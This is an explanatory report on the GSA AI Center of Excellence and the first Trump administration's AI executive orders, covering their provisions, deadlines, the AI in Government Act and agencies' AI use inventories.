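# The GSA AI Center of Excellence and the first Trump administration's AI orders, 2019 to 2020

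## The February 2019 order and the small part it gave GSA

President Donald Trump signed two executive orders on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2019 and 2020. Executive Order 13859, of February 11, 2019, launched a national strategy called the American AI Initiative. Executive Order 13960, of December 3, 2020, set principles for federal agencies' own use of AI and required agencies to publish yearly lists of those uses. In the autumn of 2019, the General Services Administration (GSA) opened an AI Center of Excellence to help agencies adopt the technology, and Congress wrote the Center into law in December 2020. Neither order mentions the Center, though a reader could easily take it for a product of them.

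GSA buys goods and services for the rest of the US government, manages its offices and runs technology that agencies share. In August 2025, for example, it opened USAi, a platform where agencies could try chat assistants and code generators for free. The Center sat in Technology Transformation Services (TTS), the part of GSA that helps other agencies with their technology. TTS worked with the CIO Council, which brings together the chief information officers in charge of computing at each agency.

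Two White House bodies are just as important here. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews agencies' spending plans and issues guidance they must follow. The White House set up the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of senior officials, in May 2018, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of federal AI duties by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The committee is part of the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates science policy across agencies.

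An executive order is a president's written instruction requiring executive branch officials to take or stop some action, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*. Agencies have to obey such orders. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, an audit by Lawrence, Cui and Ho of how far agencies carried out the AI orders, classes them as binding law. But a president cannot appropriate money, and the closing section of the White House's *Executive Order 13859—Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) told agencies to act "subject to the availability of appropriations". The same section rules out any right that a person could enforce in court. An agency that missed a deadline therefore had to explain itself to the White House, and perhaps to Congress, but a company or researcher could not sue over it.

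Presidents can also cancel their predecessors' orders, as Trump did in January 2025 with Joe Biden's main order on AI. But GAO treated Order 13859 as still in effect in September 2025, including a duty to advise the National Council for the American Worker, which no longer exists.

### A strategy for research and industry

The order describes the United States as the world leader in AI and makes it federal policy to keep that lead. Under its five principles, the country must drive technical breakthroughs across government, industry and universities; develop technical standards and lower barriers to testing and deploying AI safely; train workers; foster public trust and protect civil liberties, privacy and "American values"; and open foreign markets to American AI companies while keeping critical technology from rivals.

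The order then gives agencies six objectives for carrying out the principles: sustained investment in research, better access to federal data and computing, fewer barriers to using AI, standards that make systems harder to attack, training, and a plan to protect the US advantage. These repeat much of the principles. The main addition is the objective on data and computing, which led to GSA's only task in the order.

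Trump put the Select Committee in charge of coordination and let its co-chairs decide which agencies had to act. These "implementing agencies" were those that did basic AI research, built or deployed AI systems, gave educational grants, or regulated AI.

The order required agencies that fund research to treat AI as a priority and budget "an amount" appropriate to that priority, but it set no figure. Within 90 days of receiving their appropriations each year, the agencies had to name the programs that the priority covered and estimate the spending on each. This made federal AI spending easier to count, but any increase still depended on Congress. The administration later requested an increase in its budget proposal for fiscal 2021, which would have doubled non-defense spending on AI research by fiscal 2022, as the trade news site ExecutiveGov reported.

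The order required every agency to review its data and models for material that the "non-Federal AI research community" could use, and to improve its catalogs so that those researchers could find it. OMB had 90 days to ask the public which datasets should be opened or improved. Agencies also had to identify barriers, such as privacy protections and files that machines could not read. Six agencies with large computers or research budgets, including the Department of Energy and NASA, were to give AI work more time on their high-performance machines.

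The order's workforce provisions required agencies that give educational grants to consider AI a priority in existing fellowship and service programs, with preference for American citizens. The order also gave the president's national security adviser 120 days to organize an action plan for protection against "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". The plan could be classified in whole or in part.

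The order said little about agencies' own use of AI. It predicted that AI would affect the missions of nearly all departments, counted agencies that deploy AI among those that had to act, and included federal workers among the people to train. The Select Committee was also to offer technical advice on modernizing federal technology. But no section explained how agencies should choose or test an AI system, or disclose that they were using one. Even the definition of "artificial intelligence" as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI" points toward research, since it describes a category of spending more than a kind of machine.

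Opinions of the strategy's first year differed. In November 2019, Axios' *The unanswered questions in America's AI strategy* (2019) argued that basic questions were still holding back a coherent policy, including how far Western companies and researchers should work with foreign counterparts whose AI might serve repression. The White House published its own assessment on February 26, 2020, and AIhub's *USA releases American AI initiative annual report* (2020) noted that it was organized under six elements of the strategy. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *White House Releases American AI Initiative* (2020) listed achievements from the assessment, including a call for record research spending, international AI principles, a strategy on technical standards and a proposed framework for regulation. The call for spending and the proposed framework were only first steps, and the framework was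 by then half a year overdue.

### GSA's one task: a report on cloud computing

The order names GSA once, in section 5(c), which directed the Select Committee, "in coordination with" GSA, to send the president recommendations within 180 days on making cloud computing easier to use in federally funded AI research. Cloud computing means renting processing power and storage over the internet instead of buying and running the machines. The subject suited an agency that specializes in purchasing, but the committee was responsible for the recommendations, which were meant to help researchers. Section 5(c) did not direct GSA to help other agencies adopt AI, which the Center later did.

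The 180 days ended on August 10, 2019. The National Science and Technology Council's *Recommendations for Leveraging Cloud Computing Resources for Federally Funded Artificial Intelligence Research* (2020) is dated November 17, 2020, a little over fifteen months late. Michael Kratsios, the government's chief technology officer and a co-chair of the committee, gave no reason for the delay in his covering letter to the president. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards laboratory, had the same 180 days for its plan on AI standards and dated it August 9, 2019, a day early.

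Two of the eight authors, Dominic Sale and Eddie Tejeda, worked at GSA, and no other agency had more than one. They and their colleagues argued that a researcher can rent computing far faster than a university can buy and install it, and can use new hardware as cloud companies add it. But agencies gave researchers access to clouds in many different ways, each company's system worked differently, and few researchers had any training in them.

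The committee made four recommendations:

1. Agencies that fund AI research should run pilot projects with commercial clouds and share what they learn.
2. A task force should work out what skills researchers need to use the cloud, and how to teach them.
3. A second task force should collect good practice on managing identities and on single sign-on, so that a researcher who has logged in once can reach data held in several places.
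4. A third should find ways to let AI software run on different companies' clouds without rewriting it for each.

The first recommendation largely endorsed work already under way. The National Science Foundation had funded an intermediary that distributed cloud resources to computing researchers, trained them and managed their accounts. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had signed contracts with several cloud companies to make its public data easier to access, and the companies could sell services built on it. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the GSA Center's first partner, was building a shared platform for developing military AI.

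The paper also raised a problem that pilots could not solve. The overhead rates on research grants can affect whether a scientist rents cloud time or uses machines on campus, and a statute kept some agencies from changing those rates. The paper suggested further discussion if the law became more flexible.

None of the four recommendations assigned work to GSA. The work went to the Select Committee's operating arm, a subcommittee on machine learning and AI, which had 90 days to set up the three task forces. The deadline fell in mid-February 2021, after Trump had left office. Some of the work continued under Biden. In July 2022, the National Science and Technology Council (2022) published a report on lessons from agencies' use of commercial clouds. The Computing Community Consortium, which represents computing researchers, traced that report to the 2020 recommendations.

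According to the 2020 cloud report, the pilots could also show whether a "National Research Cloud", an idea from two Stanford scholars, was feasible. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) developed that idea into a blueprint for a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing and data for researchers. A federal task force's interim recommendations in 2022 aligned closely with the blueprint, according to Stanford HAI's *Recommendations on Implementing Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022). The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* found that by 2026 the resource had widened researchers' access to computing. The cloud report was one early step toward the resource, though the Stanford proposal came from outside government and would have existed without section 5(c).

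### Guidance on regulating AI outside government

OMB finished another overdue task on the day the cloud report appeared. Section 6 of the order gave it 180 days to tell agencies how to approach regulating AI, and required it to publish a draft for comment first. Justia's *Management and Budget Office January 13, 2020* (2020) dates the request for comments to January 13, 2020, five months after the final version was due. OMB's director, Russell Vought, signed the final version, memorandum M-21-06, which went to all departments and agencies, including independent regulators, on November 17, 2020.

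*Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020) set out ten principles for agencies to weigh when they consider rules for AI: public trust, public participation, scientific integrity, risk assessment, benefits and costs, flexibility, fairness, transparency, safety and security, and coordination between agencies. Many of these restate older federal practice on regulation, as the memorandum acknowledges. The memorandum is distinctive in requiring an agency to decide that federal regulation is necessary before it considers a new rule. The agency must also avoid a "precautionary approach" that holds AI to an impossibly high standard.

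The memorandum asks agencies to compare an AI system with the world as it would be without it. If an application lowers a risk that people already face, regulations "presumably should permit that application". A program that reads medical scans, for example, would have to do better than the existing method but would not have to be free of error. The memorandum also asks agencies to consider the kinds of error a new system introduces, since a system can make fewer errors overall and still make new kinds.

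Where a rule seemed unnecessary, agencies could instead issue guidance for a particular industry, run pilot programs with waivers from existing rules, or rely on voluntary standards. In some circumstances, they could also use their authority against state laws they judged inconsistent or burdensome enough to prevent a national market.

The law firm Wiley's *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition* called this a "relatively light touch approach". Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* described the memorandum's reasoning as nuanced and its scope as sensible, but raised concerns about the long-term effect on regulation. The memorandum warns of discrimination and loss of privacy, and a technical appendix raises the risk that an AI system's pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent". But the memorandum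 still favors leaving AI alone by default, and an agency that wanted to act on any of these dangers had to justify a rule.

The memorandum had little time to take effect under the Trump administration. Regulators had until May 17, 2021, almost four months after Biden took office, to send their plans to OMB. The plans had to list the regulators' legal powers over AI, the barriers that companies and others had reported to them, and any rules they were considering.

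Vought also wrote that agencies already used AI "in many ways", but that "government use of AI is outside the scope of this Memorandum". Twenty-one months after Trump launched the American AI Initiative, agencies had instructions on research budgets, opening their data and regulating private companies, but no common principles for the AI systems they ran. Trump signed an order on that subject sixteen days after the memorandum.

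## How GSA set up the AI Center of Excellence, and how Congress made it law

When Trump signed that order, GSA had been helping agencies adopt AI for more than a year through its AI Center of Excellence. The center was the newest branch of a consulting program that GSA had begun in 2017 for agencies with outdated technology.

### The Centers of Excellence program

The White House's Office of American Innovation designed the program, and GSA ran it. Each "center" was a team of specialists in one subject who worked alongside the staff of other agencies. The first five teams covered cloud computing, data centers and other infrastructure, customer experience, data analysis, and contact centers, which handle the public's calls and messages. GSA (2018) already listed AI among the technologies that the contact-center team could use.

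The Department of Agriculture became the first client in December 2017. The teams expected to spend two to three years there, according to Federal Times' *USDA first up in White House, GSA tech acquisition pilot* (2017). In the first phase of an engagement, which GSA later called discovery, the team studied how the agency worked and identified what should change. In the second, GSA and the agency bought the technology and put it to use. Consulting firms did much of the work. For the first phase at Agriculture, GSA hired McKinsey for infrastructure, ICF for customer experience and others for the remaining areas. GovLoop's *GSA to Launch AI Community of Practice & Center of Excellence* describes one product, a digital tool that simplified farm loans for new producers.

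Agencies paid GSA for the help, so the program depended on agencies that wanted it and had the money. Congress wrote this payment arrangement into law in December 2020. The program spent about $500,000 a year, according to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *Information Technology Modernization Centers of Excellence Program Act*. That is too little to cover large consulting contracts, so the figure presumably leaves out the work that agencies paid for.

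### From a summit to a sixth center

On September 9, 2019, the White House held a Summit on Artificial Intelligence in Government for more than 175 officials, executives and academics. Chris Liddell, a White House deputy chief of staff, told them that the government funds AI research, supplies data and regulates, and also uses AI itself. FedScoop's *White House AI Summit focuses on government as a user* described projects at three agencies. One was a Department of Health and Human Services pilot that searched for obsolete regulations, and an official said the word "telegram" was a good clue that a regulation was out of date.

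Anil Cheriyan, the director of TTS, described GSA's plans at the summit. He wanted to start with a community of practice, a network of federal employees who worked with AI or wanted to. Its members would share what they knew, and some might later join teams at other agencies. An AI center would then help agencies carry out projects.

Cheriyan was already negotiating with the JAIC, which the Pentagon had created in June 2018 to speed up the military's adoption of AI. The JAIC had grown from about half a dozen people to 112 in a year, and its director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, said hiring and contracting were its big challenges. GSA announced the partnership on September 25. Federal News Network's *GSA, DoD turn to each other for help to improve AI capabilities* (2019) called it "a partnership of convenience", because the JAIC needed help to grow and GSA wanted to set up an AI center.

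On October 8, two weeks after GSA took on the center's first client, Cheriyan announced that AI would be the program's sixth area. He planned to reuse the JAIC work at civilian agencies, according to Nextgov's *GSA Offers More Details on Artificial Intelligence Center of Excellence* (2019), and suggested that AI could help detect tax and Social Security fraud or process loans to students and farmers. But Matt Rose, who led GSA's team at the JAIC, warned that many agencies made little use of data standards and cloud services, and that their leaders' aversion to risk could discourage experiments.

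The AI Community of Practice opened in November, somewhat later than Cheriyan had planned. Cheriyan and Suzette Kent, the federal chief information officer, sponsored it, and Steven Babitch, the new head of AI work at TTS, led it. In *GSA Launches Artificial Intelligence Community of Practice* (Babitch), he invited any federal employee with a government or military email address to join. The first meeting covered chatbots, AI in grant-making and a framework for judging whether a problem was suited to AI.

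### Two accounts of why GSA acted

GSA presented the Center as part of the administration's AI strategy. When it announced the JAIC partnership, GSA wrote that the work "aligns with" that strategy, and Babitch's post on the Community of Practice began its history with Order 13859. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's one-year assessment, *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), listed the Center among the initiative's results. But Order 13859 did not require the Center. GSA's only task under the order concerned cloud computing for researchers.

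GSA created the Center "in response to this legislation", according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2020), the committee's report on a bill to authorize the Center. That is possible, since Senator Brian Schatz and three colleagues introduced the bill on May 8, 2019, exactly five months before Cheriyan's announcement. An earlier version, which LegiScan's *US SB3502* (2018) dates to September 2018, would have set up an Emerging Technology Policy Lab inside GSA. It died in committee, but it shows that some senators wanted GSA to have an AI office before Trump signed Order 13859.

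The committee's evidence is thin, though. Its footnote cites the Nextgov article on Cheriyan's announcement, but that article does not mention the bill and traces the Center to the JAIC partnership. Elsewhere in the report, the committee described the bill as codifying initiatives "established in relation to the American AI Initiative", which is close to GSA's account. The shared name is weak evidence either way, because GSA had been using "Centers of Excellence" since 2017. Most likely, GSA extended an existing program in a direction that the White House favored, presumably aware that Congress was considering a bill that would do the same.

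### What the Center did by the end of 2020

Krista Kinnard directed the Center, Babitch headed all AI work at TTS, and Cheriyan oversaw both until he left GSA. His departure was in the news by June 2020, according to GSA's *Press Mentions*. Bob De Luca, who had led the Centers of Excellence program, later became acting director of TTS.

The Center offered to help agencies find tasks that suited AI, choose a method and deploy the result. The methods ranged from computer vision to robotic process automation, in which software bots carry out routine office tasks such as moving data between forms. Much of that automation follows fixed rules and involves no learning. GSA had used bots in its own work, and its administrator, Emily Murphy, told a Federal Times reporter and others at the October event that 28 of them had saved 50,000 hours of work.

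In *Executive Interview* (Ross, 2020), a conversation with the trade publication AI Trends, Babitch divided his work into four areas: projects with agencies, the Community of Practice, products that any agency could use, and contact with companies and universities. The products, still only planned in July 2020, included a guide to investing in AI and a library of "use cases", or examples of how agencies used AI. The library was planned because agencies kept asking what others were doing. Babitch also said AI "may not be the right answer every time", and that some agencies first needed better data or trained staff.

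The Center's second client, announced in February 2020, was the Department of Labor. The work started with bots in the department's purchasing office, in the hope of extending them to the whole department. In GovCIO's *Early Successes, Partnerships With GSA AI Center of Excellence Lead*, Kinnard warned that neither AI nor bots were "magic tools", and that projects needed preparation and a leader willing to take responsibility for them.

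GSA said much more about its work for the JAIC. In October 2020, GSA and the JAIC announced five achievements from their first year:

1. In acquisition, GSA helped the JAIC hire a prime integrator, a company that coordinates the work of other suppliers, for a project on AI in combat operations. It also helped draft strategies for buying data preparation and testing.
2. In program management, it supported the award of more than $40 million in task orders, which are individual jobs under a larger contract, within four months. It also helped set up a board to decide contractors' performance fees.
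3. The partners established the Joint Common Foundation, the JAIC's shared cloud platform for building AI, and developed models for assessing its AI capabilities and workforce. They were still working on the environments in which developers would build and test software.
4. In data management, GSA supported a governance framework, a set of procedures and a catalog of the platform's data.
5. Working with the White House, the partners helped found the First Five Consortium, which was to provide AI tools for disaster response. They expected the tools to be fully ready the following year.

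Most of these are contracts, procedures and plans, and the announcement included no figures for money saved or AI systems in use. It also credited the Centers of Excellence program as a whole, so the AI Center's share is hard to separate.

Outside reviews of the JAIC were less favorable. In March 2020, GSA (2020) reported that the partnership had helped the JAIC put in place governance designed for AI. But the Pentagon's inspector general found that the JAIC had missed a March 2020 deadline for releasing a governance framework, according to C4ISRNET's *Watchdog finds the Pentagon needs to improve artificial intelligence project management* (2020). The inspector general also recommended a standard definition of AI, better data sharing and an accurate way to track projects. When GAO surveyed 39 Pentagon organizations for a 2022 review, it still found no consistent definition of AI or method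 of tracking it. By then the JAIC had counted 685 budget accounts with AI-related work, but it told Congress that the list was incomplete. These findings suggest that the partners' October announcement was generous about the JAIC's progress. They are weak evidence of the quality of the Center's advice, because GSA was an adviser and the Pentagon was responsible for its own management.

### Who awarded the JAIC's contracts

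The prime integrator was Booz Allen Hamilton, which won a five-year order worth up to $800 million in May 2020. A contract record on HigherGov lists the awarding office not as the Center but as GSA's Federal Systems Integration and Management Center (FEDSIM), which runs large technology purchases for other agencies. Booz Allen Hamilton (2020) likewise said that FEDSIM and the Defense Department had awarded it the work. GSA (2020) credited the Centers of Excellence program with helping to "scope opportunities", meaning to work out what the JAIC needed.

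So the program advised, and FEDSIM did the buying. Both were in GSA's purchasing arm, the Federal Acquisition Service, which had absorbed TTS in 2017. The government had committed about $443 million under the order by April 2025, but that figure doesn't measure the size of the Center. The JAIC and the Defense Information Systems Agency, not GSA, awarded Deloitte the main contract for the Joint Common Foundation, at an estimated $106 million over four years.

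### The AI in Government Act

The Senate committee approved its version of Schatz's bill on November 6, 2019, a month after the Center opened. The committee argued that AI could free federal employees from routine work, and cited a Deloitte estimate of up to $41.1 billion in savings a year. The House passed a companion bill on September 14, 2020. In the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), Representative Carolyn Maloney said the bill would "codify" the Center. Representative Michael Cloud said Order 13859 had not set the necessary rules or accountability for agencies that used AI.

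The bill became law on December 27, 2020, inside a large spending package. U.S. Congress' *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020) gave the Center two tasks: to "facilitate the adoption" of AI in the federal government, and to make agencies' use of it more competent and coherent. Both were to benefit the public and make government more productive. The act then set out seven duties. The Center had to:

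1. regularly bring together people from agencies, industry, federal laboratories, nonprofits and universities to discuss AI and share news of agencies' projects;
2. collect information on those projects and publish it on a public website;
3. advise GSA's administrator, OMB's director and agencies on buying and using AI;
4. help agencies apply federal data policies to AI;
5. consult agencies that run AI programs, write standards or fund projects, including the Defense, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments;
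6. advise OMB's director on policy for agencies' use of AI;
7. advise the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on AI research and national investment.

The first two duties resemble Babitch's Community of Practice and his planned library more than the project work at the JAIC. The rest mostly involve giving advice. Under the act, the Center could not approve or stop an agency's AI system, and agencies did not have to consult it before buying one.

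Congress gave the Center few resources. The administrator had to provide "necessary staff", but as far as practicable by drawing on GSA's existing workforce, including the other centers, or borrowing from other agencies. GSA could also appoint fellows from nonprofits, think tanks, universities and companies. The act's provisions on the Center do not specify a funding amount.

The Congressional Budget Office had estimated in January 2020 that the bill would cost around $2 million a year. About $1 million was for running the website, and most of the rest was for four to five new full-time employees. But the estimate was for the Senate committee's version, which would have let GSA hire temporary staff for the Center. The final act gave preference to existing staff, which made new hiring less likely.

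The committee's version would also have lasted ten years and required GSA to brief Congress annually on the Center's projects. The version the House voted on cut the term to five years and dropped the annual briefing, and nobody explained either change in the House debate. The final act kept both changes, so the Center's legal basis would expire on December 27, 2025, and Congress would receive no regular account of its work before then.

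Other parts of the act applied to the whole government. OMB had 270 days, until September 23, 2021, to publish a draft for comment and then send agencies final guidance on buying and using AI, removing barriers to it, and finding and reducing discrimination. Within 180 days of the final guidance, each agency had to publish a plan to comply or state that it neither used AI nor expected to. OMB then had to update the guidance every two years for ten years, so this duty would outlast the Center's. The Office of Personnel Management had 18 months to create or update a federal job category for AI and estimate how many workers agencies would need in it.

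The guidance also had to protect civil liberties, civil rights, and economic and national security. The committee had included privacy when describing its own version, but the word does not appear in the enacted text. Representative Jerry McNerney, the House bill's sponsor, nonetheless told colleagues that agencies' plans "must address privacy and civil liberties considerations".

### A separate law for the wider program

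A few weeks earlier, on December 3, 2020, Trump had signed another law on the Centers of Excellence, the Information Technology Modernization Centers of Excellence Program Act. He signed Order 13960 the same day. Representative Ro Khanna had introduced the act that February, as MeriTalk (2020) reported, and Senators Rob Portman and Maggie Hassan sponsored a Senate version.

This law covers the whole program and requires GSA to help agencies adopt modern technology "on a reimbursable basis", according to the White House's *Bill Announcement* (2020). AI is one of the subjects it lists, along with cloud computing, contact centers, data and infrastructure, according to *Modernization Centers of Excellence Program Act*, a summary on the government website CIO.gov. The budget office expected no significant cost because GSA was already doing most of what the law required.

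*New law enshrines modernization Centers of Excellence effort* (Nextgov, 2020) noted that the Centers of Excellence law has its own expiry date. That law does not depend on the AI in Government Act, so GSA had two legal grounds for its AI work from the end of 2020. The AI in Government Act required GSA to convene meetings, publish information and give advice for five years, largely with staff it already had. The broader Centers of Excellence law let GSA sell agencies the kind of hands-on help it had given the JAIC.

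## The December 2020 order: nine principles and a public list of AI uses

Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed on the same day as the Centers of Excellence law, covered the AI that agencies themselves run, which M-21-06 had just left out. The order's text in the Federal Register (2020) opens with ways agencies already used AI, including detecting fraud, modeling the weather and checking whether their invitations to bid followed the rules. According to the order, further adoption would "depend significantly on public trust". The Pentagon had adopted ethical principles for its own AI in February 2020, and the intelligence agencies had done the same in July. Trump's order now gave civilian agencies a set of principles.

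### What the principles ask of an agency

Section 3 requires agencies to follow nine principles when they design, develop, buy or use AI:

1. Lawful and respectful of the nation's values: the agency must obey the Constitution and other law, including law on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.
2. Purposeful and performance-driven: it must look for uses whose benefits "significantly outweigh the risks", and whose risks it can assess and manage.
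3. Accurate, reliable and effective: it must use a system only for the kind of task the system was trained for.
4. Safe, secure and resilient: its systems must withstand weaknesses, manipulation and attack.
5. Understandable: experts, users and others, "as appropriate", must be able to understand well enough how a system works and what it produces.
6. Responsible and traceable: the agency must settle which people answer for what, and should document the system's design, purchase and use along with its relevant inputs and outputs.
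7. Regularly monitored: it must keep testing its systems against the principles, and should have a way to replace or switch off any that misbehave.
8. Transparent: it must disclose relevant information to Congress, the public and others with a stake.
9. Accountable: it must enforce safeguards, audit its own compliance and train the staff responsible for AI.

GSA had a system of the kind the order mentions, a tool for reviewing solicitations. According to GSA's *AI use case inventory* (2025), the tool collects solicitations for information and communications technology from SAM.gov, the government's contracting website. A text-analysis model then checks each solicitation for the compliance language it should contain and marks it as non-compliant if that language is missing. GSA asks each agency to check the results for its own solicitations, and GSA staff also review a random sample every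 month.

Several of the principles apply to this tool. If GSA trained the model on technology purchases, the third principle would bar it from using the model on road repair contracts without further work. Under the fifth, a contracting officer whose document fails should be able to find out what was missing. The sixth requires GSA to settle who corrects a wrong result, the agency that wrote the solicitation or the team that runs the tool. The monthly reviews are the sort of regular testing the seventh requires, provided GSA acts on the errors it finds. GSA would also need a way to withdraw the tool if errors increased, and agencies would then go back to reading the documents themselves.

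### Which principles an auditor could check

An auditor could check some of this from records, including who is responsible for the tool, the dates and results of the monthly reviews, and which staff have had training. The auditor could also watch someone switch the tool off. But the order does not say what counts as passing or how often "regularly" is, so an agency that tested a system once every three years could argue that it had complied.

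Accuracy and security are measurable once someone chooses a threshold, a choice the order leaves to others. The remaining principles are harder to check. No test shows whether a system exhibits "due respect for our Nation's values", and honest officials could disagree about whether benefits significantly outweigh risks or whether an explanation is sufficient. The first principle includes the duty to obey existing law, which is enforceable but already bound agencies before the order.

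Under the order, agencies "shall" test their systems, but they "should" document them and have a means of switching them off. In legal drafting, "should" usually signals advice, so two of the easiest duties to check are also among the weakest. Section 2 is softer still, with agencies "guided by" principles that section 3 tells them to follow. *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government*, the White House's public summary, also used "guided by".

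The order also does not grade systems by the harm they could do. A mistake by the solicitation tool wastes some of a contracting officer's time, while a similar mistake by software that sorts disability claims could leave someone without income for months, yet the same nine principles apply to both. GSA's later inventory does have a column for whether a system affects people's rights or safety, and it lists the solicitation tool as "neither".

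The order left the missing detail to OMB, giving it 180 days, until June 1, 2021, to publish a roadmap of the guidance it would write or revise. In a December 2023 audit, GAO accepted Biden's October 2023 order as that roadmap, which makes it more than two years late. Agencies therefore had to begin judging their systems against the principles using only the order and OMB's older, general policies on information technology.

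### Who and what fell outside

The order excludes the Department of Defense, so it did not cover the Center's partnership with the JAIC, where the Pentagon's own ethical principles applied instead. The order also excludes agencies, and parts of agencies, that work wholly in intelligence, but it still covers the rest of a department that has an intelligence office.

The order also excludes independent regulatory agencies, though this is clear only from a cross-reference to the US Code. One of them, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told GAO that it had no AI uses but still named a responsible official. The order did not require these regulators to list their own AI uses, even though M-21-06 gave them instructions on how to approach other people's AI.

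Three kinds of AI are exempt even at agencies that the order covers:

- AI in defense or national security systems. A statute defines these, but the Federal Register text adds "or as determined by the agency", so an agency has some power to exempt its own systems.
- AI inside common commercial products, such as word processors and map navigation.
- Research and development, although the principles should inform research aimed at future government use.

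The order otherwise covers old and new systems, AI embedded in larger systems, and AI that contractors build for an agency's mission, so an agency cannot avoid the principles by hiring a company to do the work.

The order exempted research, but State Department officials told GAO that they had listed research projects because they expected the projects to go into use later. The order's definition of AI also left some doubt about which systems it covered. As a "reference point", the order used a 2018 defense law whose definition includes systems that learn from data or handle unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight. Software bots that follow fixed rules, like much of the automation the Center promoted, probably fall outside that definition. If so, the order did not cover some of the Center's civilian work either.

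### From instructions to a public list

The inventory procedure in section 5 turns the principles into tasks with deadlines. The CIO Council first had to publish the criteria and format for the inventories. Each agency then had to list its current and planned uses of AI every year, excluding classified and sensitive ones.

While making the list, the agency also had to review the AI it was already running for anything inconsistent with the order. It had to write a plan to fix or retire each system that failed, and an official chosen by the agency had to approve the plan. Meanwhile, the agency had to share its list with other agencies, partly so that those with similar uses could learn from one another, and then publish it. The order does not require agencies to publish the plans, so a reader of the public list might not learn that the agency had found fault with a system on it.

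Almost every deadline was counted from the previous step, so a delay at the start pushed back everything after it. The CIO Council's instructions were due on February 1, 2021, twelve days after Biden took office, but they are dated October 6, about eight months late. The table gives the date for each step if everyone used all the time allowed.

| Step | Time allowed | On schedule | Counting from the actual instructions |
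|---|---|---|---|
| CIO Council issues instructions | 60 days from the order | February 1, 2021 | October 6, 2021 |
| Agencies complete their lists | 180 days from the instructions | July 31, 2021 | April 4, 2022 |
| Agencies share lists with one another | 60 days from the lists | September 29, 2021 | June 3, 2022 |
| Officials approve plans to fix or retire systems | 120 days from the lists | November 28, 2021 | August 2, 2022 |
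| Agencies publish their lists | 120 days from the lists | November 28, 2021 | August 2, 2022 |
| Agencies carry out the plans | 180 days from approval | May 27, 2022 | January 29, 2023 |

The Federal Data Strategy's *Community and Shared Actions*, part of a government-wide plan for managing data in 2021, set a third date. It included milestones for starting work on the order, and ExecutiveGov reported that one was an inventory of unclassified AI uses by December 31, 2021. That was five months later than the order's schedule allowed, and the late instructions then gave agencies another three months. Agencies began publishing their first lists in June 2022, according to Digital Government Hub's *2024 Federal Agency Inventories of AI Use Cases*, so the earliest appeared before the revised deadline.

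The 2021 template required only six items for each use, according to GAO: its name, the agency and office responsible, a contact, a summary of what the AI does, its stage of development, and whether the agency should withhold it from the public list. The choices for stage were "planned", in production for less than six months, in production for less than a year, and in production for longer, with no "other" option. The Department of Veterans Affairs wrote "FDA approved" for one system because, its officials explained, none of the choices fitted.

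The template did not require agencies to report whether they had tested a system, what data it relied on or whether it followed the nine principles. The order called for a review against the principles, but an agency could complete the required part of the template without recording the result. The first round therefore listed the AI that agencies had or planned, with little evidence of whether it was trustworthy. The 2023 instructions added a question on whether each use was consistent with the order, along with dates and information about the developer.

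### What the order asked of GSA

The order gave GSA two tasks that no other covered agency had, both concerning personnel. Within 90 days, by March 3, 2021, the Presidential Innovation Fellows program had to choose priority areas of expertise and open an AI track. The program, which GSA runs from TTS alongside the Center, brings technologists and executives from outside government to work in agencies, usually for a year. According to GSA's *New cohorts of Presidential Innovation Fellows will focus on high-impact priorities, AI*, the program had placed more than 250 fellows in over 50 agencies since 2012.

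GAO found that GSA met this requirement with a track called "data strategy and AI", which covers data management, machine learning and data science. GSA officials said the track began in March 2020, nine months before Trump signed the order. They may have meant March 2021, when the task was due, but GAO repeats the earlier date in its own account. If that date is right, GSA had already done what the order required. The track was only one part of the program. The first group of fellows to work solely on AI, eleven people, started in June 2024 under Biden's order, according to Government Executive's *GSA announces 11 new Presidential Innovation Fellows to focus on AI* (2024).

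GSA's other task was to help the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, inventory rotation programs, through which federal employees work temporarily in another post. The personnel office had 45 days for the inventory, and 180 more for a report on how rotations could spread AI expertise. By September 2023 it had produced neither, according to GAO. Officials at the personnel office wanted to define AI jobs and the skills they need before asking agencies about rotations. Because GSA's role was to coordinate with the personnel office, it could hardly finish the task alone.

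The order does not mention the Center. Section 6 is the closest to the Center's work, since it required the CIO Council to recommend forums where agencies could cooperate on AI. GSA's Community of Practice fit that description, but the section does not name any forums.

### Whether the Center helped with the inventories

Babitch's planned library of use cases would have resembled an inventory, and GSA's *Artificial Intelligence Community*, the web page of the Community of Practice, listed sharing use cases as one of the group's purposes. The AI in Government Act also required the Center to publish information on agencies' projects, a duty that overlapped heavily with the lists the CIO Council was supposed to organize.

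GSA's one traceable contribution was the definition of a use case as "specific challenges or opportunities that AI may solve", which GAO noted the CIO Council's instructions took from the Centers of Excellence program. The definition is loose because it describes a problem that AI might address more than a system that exists. That suits consultants looking for projects better than auditors counting software. It may have encouraged agencies to list ideas alongside working systems, though the order's request for planned uses would have had that effect anyway.

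Beyond the definition, the evidence suggests that the Center offered general education rather than help with the inventories. GAO confirmed that the Center had held events, hosted working groups and published a newsletter, but did not mention any help with compiling or checking lists. GSA's *AICoP FY23 Report*, the Community of Practice's review of its 2023 fiscal year, includes a discussion of how the community's activities matched federal policy. That discussion cites section 3 of the order, which contains the principles, but not section 5, on inventories. The community's working groups published a toolkit on AI governance and "data model cards", which could have helped an agency with documentation. Speakers at its events also presented agencies' AI projects, including a State Department chatbot.

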